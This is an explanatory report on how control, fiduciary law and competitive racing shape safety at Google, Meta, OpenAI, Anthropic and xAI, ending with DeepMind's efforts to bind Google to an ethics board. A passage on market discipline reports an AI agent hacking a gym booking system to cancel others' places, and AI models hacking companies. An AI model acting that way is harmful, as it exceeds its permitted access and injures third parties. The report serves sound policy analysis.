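# Profit, Competition and Safety at Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Labs Founded in Response

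## Who controls the leading AI companies, and what do they owe their owners?

The debate over whether AI developers can be trusted with safety is mostly about five American companies: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. Several of their leaders have warned that the technology could do grave harm. All five have investors who expect a return. Safety here means preventing serious harm from AI, which takes money and time. Whether a company will commit both depends partly on who controls it and what the law requires of those people.

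Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998. It now belongs to a holding company, Alphabet, and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg runs, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026, so whoever controls SpaceX also controls xAI.

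| Company | Founded | Legal form | Who can outvote whom | Main source of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (Alphabet) | 1998 | Ordinary corporation, listed | Page and Brin together (52.7% of votes) can outvote all other shareholders | Advertising |
| Meta | 2004 | Ordinary corporation, listed | Zuckerberg alone (about 61%) can outvote all other shareholders | Advertising |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent | The nonprofit, not the investors, appoints the directors | ChatGPT subscriptions and fees from businesses |
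| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | A trust elects most directors; on completion of the share listing, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of votes on general matters | Fees for the use of Claude |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 2023 | Part of an ordinary corporation, listed | Musk alone (about 82% after the June 2026 listing) can outvote all other shareholders | Leases of computing power, the coding tool Cursor, Grok |

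Meta took in $201 billion in 2025. When the company announced the figure, Zuckerberg said he looked forward to "advancing personal superintelligence" (Meta, 2026). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. SpaceX took in $7.6 billion from AI in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That is a little over half of the company's revenue, and some of it reportedly came from deals with its direct rivals Anthropic and Google.

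### How a minority of the shares can carry a majority of the votes

In the simplest kind of company, each share has one vote, so whoever owns most of the shares controls the company. A company with dual-class shares sells the public shares with one vote each, while its founders and early backers hold shares that typically have ten votes each, so they can control the company without owning most of it.

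In a company with 100 shares, the founder might hold ten shares with ten votes each, while the public holds the other 90 with one vote each. The founder would then have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, while owning 10% of the shares. With this ten-to-one voting ratio, the founder keeps a majority by holding more than one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9%.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5.82 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 836 million Class B shares with ten. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, so together they hold 52.7% of the votes with 748 million shares, about 11% of the voting stock. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists another 5.4 billion Class C shares, which ordinarily have no vote and let the company pay its staff in stock without diluting the founders' control. Including Class C,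 the founders' voting stock is about 6% of all Alphabet's shares, not counting any Class C shares they own. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it, so Page and Brin cannot sell their Class B shares and keep the ten votes each carries.

Zuckerberg's position is stronger because he does not need a partner to win a vote. He owns nearly all of Meta's Class B stock and so has about 61% of the votes, according to an April 2026 filing by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors with religious roots. His stake in the company is roughly 13%, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, an investor network. The Class B shares present at the May 2026 annual meeting carried 3.4 billion votes and the Class A shares fewer than 1.8 billion, based on share counts in Meta's filing, which Boardroom Alpha (2026) reproduces. Outside shareholders would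 therefore have lost by nearly two to one even if all those present had voted against Zuckerberg.

Shareholders at both companies have asked for one vote per share. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* sets out the Alphabet proposal, which would phase in the change over seven years or another period the board could justify. The proposal cannot pass without the votes of Page and Brin, the founders whose extra votes it would remove.

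The newer companies have gone further. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk will have 82.4% of the votes after the listing, and holders of Class B shares can elect a majority of the board on their own. SpaceX will also be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors. Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company too. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders receives one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. That share has no claim on profits, whereas the votes of Alphabet's founders come with a large investment in the company.

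### What an ordinary board owes its shareholders

Shareholders elect the board, and state law governs what the directors may do with the company's money. For Alphabet and most other large American companies, that is Delaware law. It requires directors to meet a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than themselves.

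Courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts, and does not ask whether their decision was wise. The standard teaching example is *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, an Illinois case from 1968. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the directors refused to install floodlights for night games, a decision he believed was losing the club money. The team's president reportedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood. The court dismissed the suit. A board that holds back an AI model for three months of extra testing has a stronger defense than the Cubs' directors did, since it can point to the lawsuits, regulatory action and loss of customers that a bad release might bring.

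The two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, adopted a defense against their minority shareholder, eBay, to preserve the site's public-service culture. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck the defense down, ruling that people who choose the for-profit form must try to create value for stockholders. Directors can therefore spend a great deal on the public good if they can connect it to the company's long-run value, but they cannot safely announce that the public good comes before the shareholders' return.

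The law also requires directors to take a minimum of care. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Four years later, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors proceed because the shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors can meet this standard easily, since a shareholder has to show something close to a complete failure to try. Such a suit also seeks compensation for the company's losses, not for the people who fell ill. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and a board with a working committee of that kind would be hard to hold liable on these grounds. SpaceX's shareholders may find it even harder to sue, because Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has since 2025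 let listed companies require a minimum stake of up to 3% of the stock to bring such suits.

Directors of an ordinary corporation may therefore spend heavily on safety, but they seldom have to. Alphabet describes its governance as "designed to promote long-term shareholder value creation". That aim allows caution but does not require it when the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

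A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance three things, which Anthropic lists for prospective investors: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The directors of such a company can say openly that they gave up profit for safety, which Craigslist's directors could not do.

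Under Delaware's statute, only stockholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation balance competing interests, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. The courts defer to any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment might approve. People injured by the company's product can still bring an ordinary injury claim, but they cannot sue on the grounds that the directors gave too little weight to humanity's interests. Stockholders normally elect the board, as they do in other corporations, so the legal form does not by itself change who controls the company. Anthropic has added a trust that elects most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust exists to serve a purpose rather than to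 enrich beneficiaries.

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose and may not pay out profits, and usually the state attorney general is the official who can sue them. A nonprofit that controls a for-profit company can, in principle, order it to forgo income for the sake of the mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. After several changes of structure, it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and gives its valuation as $852 billion.

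Enforcement is a weak point of both forms. Stockholders of a public benefit corporation have good reason to watch its directors closely, but little reason to complain that the company makes too much money. An attorney general has no stake in the profits and can hold a charity to its mission, but must also oversee thousands of other charities and has no particular expertise in AI.

### Two halves of the trust question

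Whether these companies can be trusted to put safety first depends partly on whether their owners' interests push against it. They might, because a company keeps the income from an early release, while people outside the transaction bear part of the harm if it goes wrong. Economists call such harm an externality. Being a public benefit corporation does not obviously remove this pressure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought Anthropic's share-sale filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal business.

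Owners do not all want the same thing. Alphabet's 2026 ballot included shareholder proposals on board oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation and the use of data in AI, according to Boardroom Alpha. The board opposed all of them, and all failed. Some outside owners were asking for more care, but the founders had enough votes to defeat the proposals.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a founder's secure control can protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but also leaves decisions about safety to a very small group. Shareholders could not remove Page and Brin for accepting a bad year for the sake of caution, or for ignoring every warning they received. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, a Meta shareholder, argues that the second has already happened at Meta, and that Zuckerberg's control enabled governance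 failures that led to heavy penalties, according to Boardroom Alpha's summary of its proposal. Meta's board opposes the proposal.

Founders with secure control still have reason to care about money. Page and Brin each draw a salary of $1 a year, but their voting stock was worth some $235 billion at the end of 2025, based on the Alphabet Class C share price of about $314. Shareholders cannot fire them, but a 10% fall in the share price would cost the two founders more than $23 billion. Their control lets them choose caution at their own expense, and whether they do so depends on their character and beliefs.

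### Kinds of safety

How a company should be judged also depends on the type of harm. Some harms are accidents, as when an AI agent working on a firm's servers deletes the wrong files. In misuse, the model works as its makers intended, but a person uses it to commit fraud, break into computers or make a weapon. In loss of control, an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not choose, and they cannot correct or stop it. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, aims mainly to prevent loss of control, though it also helps with accidents. Everyday harm to users includes a chatbot encouraging a teenager's self-harm, or keeping a lonely person talking because long conversations are good for business.

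A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses does nothing for the teenager, and a laboratory could publish the best research on loss of control while selling a product that children use compulsively. The commercial incentives also differ. A customer whose files vanish will complain, sue or leave, and the family of an injured user may sue, so the company bears part of the cost of those harms. The victims of misuse are often people who never dealt with the company. Loss of control at its worst would harm everyone, but shareholders' financial losses would be limited to the value of their shares.

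## Does competition for profit make AI developers less careful?

Competition could make AI developers careless because safety work takes time. A company that spends three extra months testing a model, or retrains one that behaved badly in tests, releases it later, and the first company to offer a more capable model may take most of the reward. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that an early leader can lock in customers who find it troublesome to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that the leader learns from its users' corrections and can use its better models to help build the next ones. Much of the harm from a bad release also falls on people other than the developer and its customers, so the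 developer bears the whole cost of delaying a release for more tests but gets only part of the benefit.

The reward for leading may be smaller than claimed. Companies that come second can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, and the larger that advantage is, the less reason there is to hurry. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, observes that companies have repeatedly contested the lead in AI models while prices have fallen. A lead of a few months is worth less than a monopoly. But continued competition also leaves companies no safe time to slow down, because a close rival can overtake any company that stops to test.

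### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two equally capable firms compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to be careful or to rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. The winner has a 1% risk of an accident if it was careful and a 10% risk if it rushed. An accident destroys the prize, costs the winner 200 and costs outsiders 5,000.

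Winning with care is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 97 on average. Winning with haste is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. Multiplying each figure by the chance of winning gives the expected payoffs:

| Choices | Careful firm expects | Hasty firm expects | Expected harm to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 48.5 | – | 50 |
| One careful, one hasty | 19.4 | 56 | 410 |
| Both hasty | – | 35 | 500 |

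A firm whose rival is careful gets 56 by rushing and 48.5 by taking care. If the rival rushes, the firm gets 35 by rushing and 19.4 by taking care. Each firm therefore does better by rushing whatever its rival does, but when both rush, each gets 35 instead of the 48.5 it would get if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The expected losses of outsiders, who have no say in the choice, rise tenfold when both firms rush.

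A firm with no rival would be sure to win, so its payoff would be 97 if it took care and 70 if it rushed. It would therefore take care even if it ignored the outsiders. In this example, competition causes firms to rush, and the outsiders' exposure determines how much damage that does.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known formal version of the argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

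A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1. For a company, high enmity would mean that coming second is worth almost nothing.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which will seldom change the result if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but will usually decide it if they range from 0 to 0.5.

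Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ is at least *en*.

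The risk therefore rises with the number of teams. When µ and enmity (*e*) are both 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More enmity also raises the risk. For two teams with µ at 1, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, µ at 2 and *e* at 1, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. It is 42% if everyone knows everyone's capability, because the leader can see how close the second team is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can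 lower the risk, since a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

The percentages depend on the chosen units and are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. It leaves out harm to outsiders and assumes only that every team loses its whole payoff in a disaster. Even so, the teams take risks that they would all prefer to avoid.

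### What newer models and an experiment add

Economists have since built richer models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. As in the Oxford model, adding firms increases both speed and the risk of catastrophe. With enough firms, they keep racing even when the winner should expect to lose more than it gains by reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. That would explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology, but so would a sincere belief that their own company is the safest.

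*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much of the rush to develop AI comes from competition and how much from each lab bearing only part of the risk. It models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each lab may put into research would extend the period to 69 months and reduce that chance to 4.1%.

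Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to make the labs race at that speed. The size of the gap between racing and restraint is therefore an illustration, and its division into causes is more informative. The contest explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged over the two orders of removing the two causes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the contest explains 44%. The common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff and gives no weight to anyone else's losses, so even entirely selfish labs would be better off under it.

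Competition can also make firms too slow. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms each decide whether to launch now or test privately first. If their technologies are similar, each firm will learn whether its own product is safe when the other launches, so each may wait for the other to go first. Waiting is more likely when private tests reveal little. When private tests reveal a lot and the first to launch gains a large share of the market, both may launch earlier than they would if they decided together.

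There is little direct evidence on how people behave in races to develop AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

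The data did not support the predictions that the two researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were about as reckless as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the rival's last move. Players tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker, with a statistically significant effect in one version of the analysis but not in another. The setbacks hurt only the risk-taker, so the experiment cannot show how people act when their risks could hurt outsiders. It does suggest that recklessness spreads between rivals, which the racing argument depends on.

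### When rivals can afford to trust each other

Askell and colleagues define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of care, and identify five conditions that make it more likely. Developers trust their rivals to cooperate, they all gain a lot if all are careful, a developer loses little by being the only careful one, it gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and they all lose a lot if all rush. In the invented example, the last four conditions correspond to the payoffs 48.5, 19.4, 56 and 35.

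Trust alone achieves nothing there, because even a firm certain that its rival would be careful would earn more by rushing (56) than by taking care (48.5). The payoffs have to change first. If an accident cost the winner 400 instead of 200, mutual care would pay each firm 47.5, while rushing against a careful rival would pay only 40. Against a hasty rival, however, rushing would pay 25 and care 19. Each firm would then want to do whatever the other did, and care would be the better choice if a firm thought its rival was more than about 44% likely to be careful.

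It is disputed whether AI companies would each prefer to pause if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and models the problem they describe. In the model, when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from going further, each firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. In that case, firms that distrust each other enough race until disaster strikes, but firms with a great deal of trust almost always stop.

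*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rivalry between states, denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate how much their own racing provokes others, so racing may be against a country's own interest. If that also holds for companies, those that judged their interests better would race less, and there would be less need for trust or regulation to restrain them.

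These models also qualify the Oxford finding, in *Racing to the Precipice*, that knowing a rival's capability is dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy is dangerous, because a firm that can hide its newest model for some time can build up a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the teams in the Oxford model choose only once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and slow down or speed up in response.

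### The market and liability argument

Mark Zuckerberg argued the opposite in a post on X on September 15, 2026, after rival executives had called for a joint slowdown. He wrote that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so "labs have a strong natural incentive to make their ..." (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He also said that labs neglecting alignment would fall behind (Kanchwala, *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*) and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). As evidence that companies act on these incentives, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent by several months.

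The first argument is that safety need not slow a company down. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so some alignment work improves what the company sells. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same point when he called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this argument assumes that µ is large and that a developer therefore gains little by skimping on safety.

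Customers can also punish a company that skimps on care. In the invented example, suppose buyers notice when the winner has rushed and pay less for its product. If they pay 11% less, neither firm gains by rushing when the other is careful. If they pay 35% less, each firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Economists who study product safety generally accept that markets work this way when buyers know how safe a product is.

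Liability can have the same effect. In the example, the winner's accident bill was 200. If courts raise it above 300, a firm no longer gains by rushing against a careful rival, so mutual care becomes stable. Above 525, a firm does best by being careful even if its rival rushes. Since 525 is about a tenth of the 5,000 that outsiders lose, courts could change the firms' behavior without making them pay for all the harm. Choi and colleagues give a reason not to charge the full amount, which is that a company also doesn't capture all the good its product does. If customers gain three times as much as the company earns, making it pay for all the harm could keep a worthwhile product off the market.

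The record of other industries also partly supports Zuckerberg's argument. Drug companies gain enormously from being first to market, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that liability, the market and regulation make these companies bear more of the consequences of their failures. The support is only partial because drug companies need a regulator's permission to sell.

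### Harms that buyers and courts miss

Market discipline works best when the buyer suffers the harm and notices it. Zuckerberg's argument is about agents that are misaligned with their users, but an agent can serve its user well at other people's expense. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the reservation system and canceled other people's places. Because the user got what he wanted, the market gives the developer little reason to prevent such harm. In larger cases the victims have been companies, which can at least sue. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, as saying that AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies at least three times.

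Buyers also have trouble detecting rare dangers. In the example, a careful winner avoids an accident 99% of the time and a hasty one 90%, so a customer learns very little from a release that goes well about whether the firm was careful. The larger and rarer the accident, the longer customers would need to watch to tell the firms apart. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect either. Developers may not know how dangerous their own models are, in which case even an honest company will spend too little on safety.

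Courts can make a company pay for harms that its customers ignore, but only up to what it owns. A firm in the example that has only 250 cannot pay a bill of 300, so rushing remains its best choice however much outsiders lose or the court awards. Insurance helps only up to what the insurer can pay. Victims must also prove which firm caused the accident. If they can do so in only one case in ten, the award would have to be 5,250, more than the outsiders lost, to have the same effect as a certain bill of 525.

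The liability needed also grows with the prize. The two thresholds are 3 and 5.25 times what the winner stands to gain, or $3 trillion and $5.25 trillion for a prize of $1 trillion. These ratios depend on the invented odds, but whatever the odds, a company whose main asset is its place in the AI race may be unable to pay damages several times as large as the value of winning it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which developers will have to earn back.

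For some harms, there would be nobody to compensate or no court to order compensation. Lawsuits would be no use if an AI escaped human control and killed a large part of humanity. Future generations cannot sue, and no single company is clearly responsible for a diffuse harm such as people losing trust in what they read online. Askell and colleagues add that a sudden leap in capability could give one company an overwhelming advantage before customers or judges had time to react.

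### Do rich companies have more to lose?

Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI, which a serious accident could damage through lawsuits, regulation or a collapse of trust. Defenders of large incumbents argue that this makes them more careful than a start-up with less to lose. The example supports this argument up to a point. If an accident would also destroy an existing business worth more than 325, the firm's total loss would exceed 525, and it would choose care whatever its rival did.

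Some formal work supports this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms whose profits end permanently if a disaster occurs. Racing is the only possible outcome when the risk, the pace of safety research and current profits are all low, and restraint is the only possible outcome when all three are high. The model counts only the firms' own losses, so executives who also cared about the public would find restraint easier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can lower the risk when there are few competitors, because firms with more to spend put some of it into safety.

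However, if only the incumbent takes care, it avoids causing an accident itself but does little to prevent one. In the example, if the incumbent takes care while a poorer rival rushes, the rival wins 80% of the time, and expected harm to outsiders falls only from 500 to 410.

An existing business can also be a reason to hurry. A company that sells advertising beside search results could lose that income if a rival's chatbot answers people's questions first. Suppose losing the race would destroy the company's existing business as surely as an accident would. Hurrying is then the better choice in the example whatever the rival does, and its advantage grows with the value of that business. Whether wealth makes a company cautious depends on whether it fears causing a disaster more than being overtaken.

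### The race to the top

Rivalry might also spread good practice. In a race to the top, one developer adopts a costly precaution, such as publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests. If customers then prefer its products, researchers want to work there, or regulators treat the precaution as the standard, competitors copy it to avoid falling behind.

There is some support for the theory that one firm's caution can make its rivals more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too because the race becomes less urgent, which can leave all of them better off. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were also more likely to switch to safe development after their rival made a safe choice.

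One lab's care may have only a small effect on the others. When one lab in Gan's model adopts the pace that a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way, so risk falls by less than it would under the rule. In the invented example with its original numbers, one firm's care doesn't make its rivals more careful, because a careful firm is easy to beat. Rivals copy a careful firm only when an accident costs the winner more than 300, which makes matching that firm's care more profitable than exploiting it. Customers or courts must therefore already have made haste expensive before other firms will follow a careful one.

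Outsiders must also be able to see a precaution to reward it. A company can advertise a published safety policy, but customers will rarely notice that it turned down a profitable experiment. Rivals may therefore copy the policy without giving up profitable experiments themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two attempts by industries to police themselves: Responsible Care, a program of the American chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. Experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, perhaps because it works with a government regulator that can punish plants that fall short.

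## Could DeepMind bind Google to safety from the inside?

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, spent about seven years trying to secure controls over its work that Google could not override. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010 to build AGI. They worried about misuse, especially in weapons and surveillance, and about losing control of an AI more capable than people. They wanted the controls more to guard against those dangers than to prevent everyday harm to users.

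The most detailed account of their attempt is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The story of the negotiations therefore comes largely from DeepMind's side, and Google's reasons are described mostly by people Google turned down. Press reports from the time confirm parts of the story but are hard to reconcile with others.

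### The conditions of the sale

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind, but Google won. Larry Page led the deal himself, according to a Re/code report quoted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014). Google would not disclose the price. Re/code put it at $400 million, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) at $400 million to $500 million, and *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) at more than $500 million. The Guardian later reported £400 million, about $660 million at the time.

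Google promised DeepMind's founders that it would set up an ethics and safety board and would not use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. He said he had not been privy to the details. If he was right, DeepMind's owners gave up money partly for the board, which suggests that they took it seriously.

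Google may also have signed a stronger commitment. *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported in 2019 that the two companies had agreed to a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. According to 9to5Google, the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

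Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders do not know how binding it was. That would depend partly on who could decide that a system counted as AGI, since the board's control would not begin until then, and on who could sue if Google ignored the agreement. After the sale Google owned DeepMind and could choose its directors, so it controlled both parties to the contract. Unless the agreement gave rights to an outsider, such as a trustee or the former shareholders, DeepMind's managers could do little to enforce it.

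The promise about weapons was also hard to enforce. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", as Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who was a member. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, excerpted in Time, the others present included Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk left thinking the board was worthless. Isaacson calls it the "first and only meeting", and Mallaby agrees. Their agreement is good evidence because Isaacson's account draws on Musk's side and Mallaby's on Hassabis's.

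Musk had already quarreled with Page about the dangers of AI. In December 2015 he and Hoffman were among the first backers of OpenAI, and Google could hardly keep showing confidential research to people who were funding a new rival to DeepMind. The problem would have been hard to avoid, because few people in 2015 knew enough about advanced AI to oversee DeepMind without having a stake in the field themselves.

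The public heard nothing of this. In January 2016 the Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would release any information about the ethics board. He said that DeepMind had convened it, that it was "progressing very well", and that its main purpose for now was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still refused to name the members or confirm that they had ever met.

If Mallaby and Isaacson are right, the board had met for the last time five months before Hassabis gave that answer. He may have expected to revive it with new members. A DeepMind spokesperson told the Guardian in 2017 that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that it would take a lot of time to get them up to speed. Even if Hassabis did expect that, the company let people believe in a safeguard that was not working.

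The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had publicized the dangers of advanced AI, defended the secrecy. He told the Guardian that the board was meant for long-term issues, so doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly. He also said he knew of no other small company that had set up a mechanism to make its buyer use its inventions ethically. But Bostrom said he did not know what was happening inside Alphabet, and his defense works only if somebody there was still setting up the board.

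### Project Mario

The founders next tried to change who controlled DeepMind. In 2015 Google reorganized itself under Alphabet, which could own other businesses alongside Google, and DeepMind might become one of them. The campaign for independence was codenamed Project Mario.

According to Mallaby, the talks concerned a semi-independent company with nine directors: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Decisions would have required five votes, so either side would have needed at least two independents to outvote the other. If DeepMind's directors had opposed releasing a model they thought dangerous, Alphabet would have had to persuade two independents, whereas in an ordinary subsidiary it could replace the directors who objected. The arrangement would have protected safety only if Alphabet could not choose, dismiss or decline to reappoint the independents.

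A term sheet followed in 2016. Term sheets set out the main points of a deal, usually before the parties are legally bound to complete it. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, then objected that AI was central to Google's products. His objection was reasonable, because Google was building machine learning into search, translation and its phones, and the plan would have weakened its control over one of its two leading AI laboratories. The other, Google Brain, was in California and worked more closely with the product teams.

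DeepMind's leaders prepared to leave Google with funding of $5 billion from outside backers, including $1 billion pledged by Hoffman. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let DeepMind go, according to Mallaby's book and Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which repeats the book's account.

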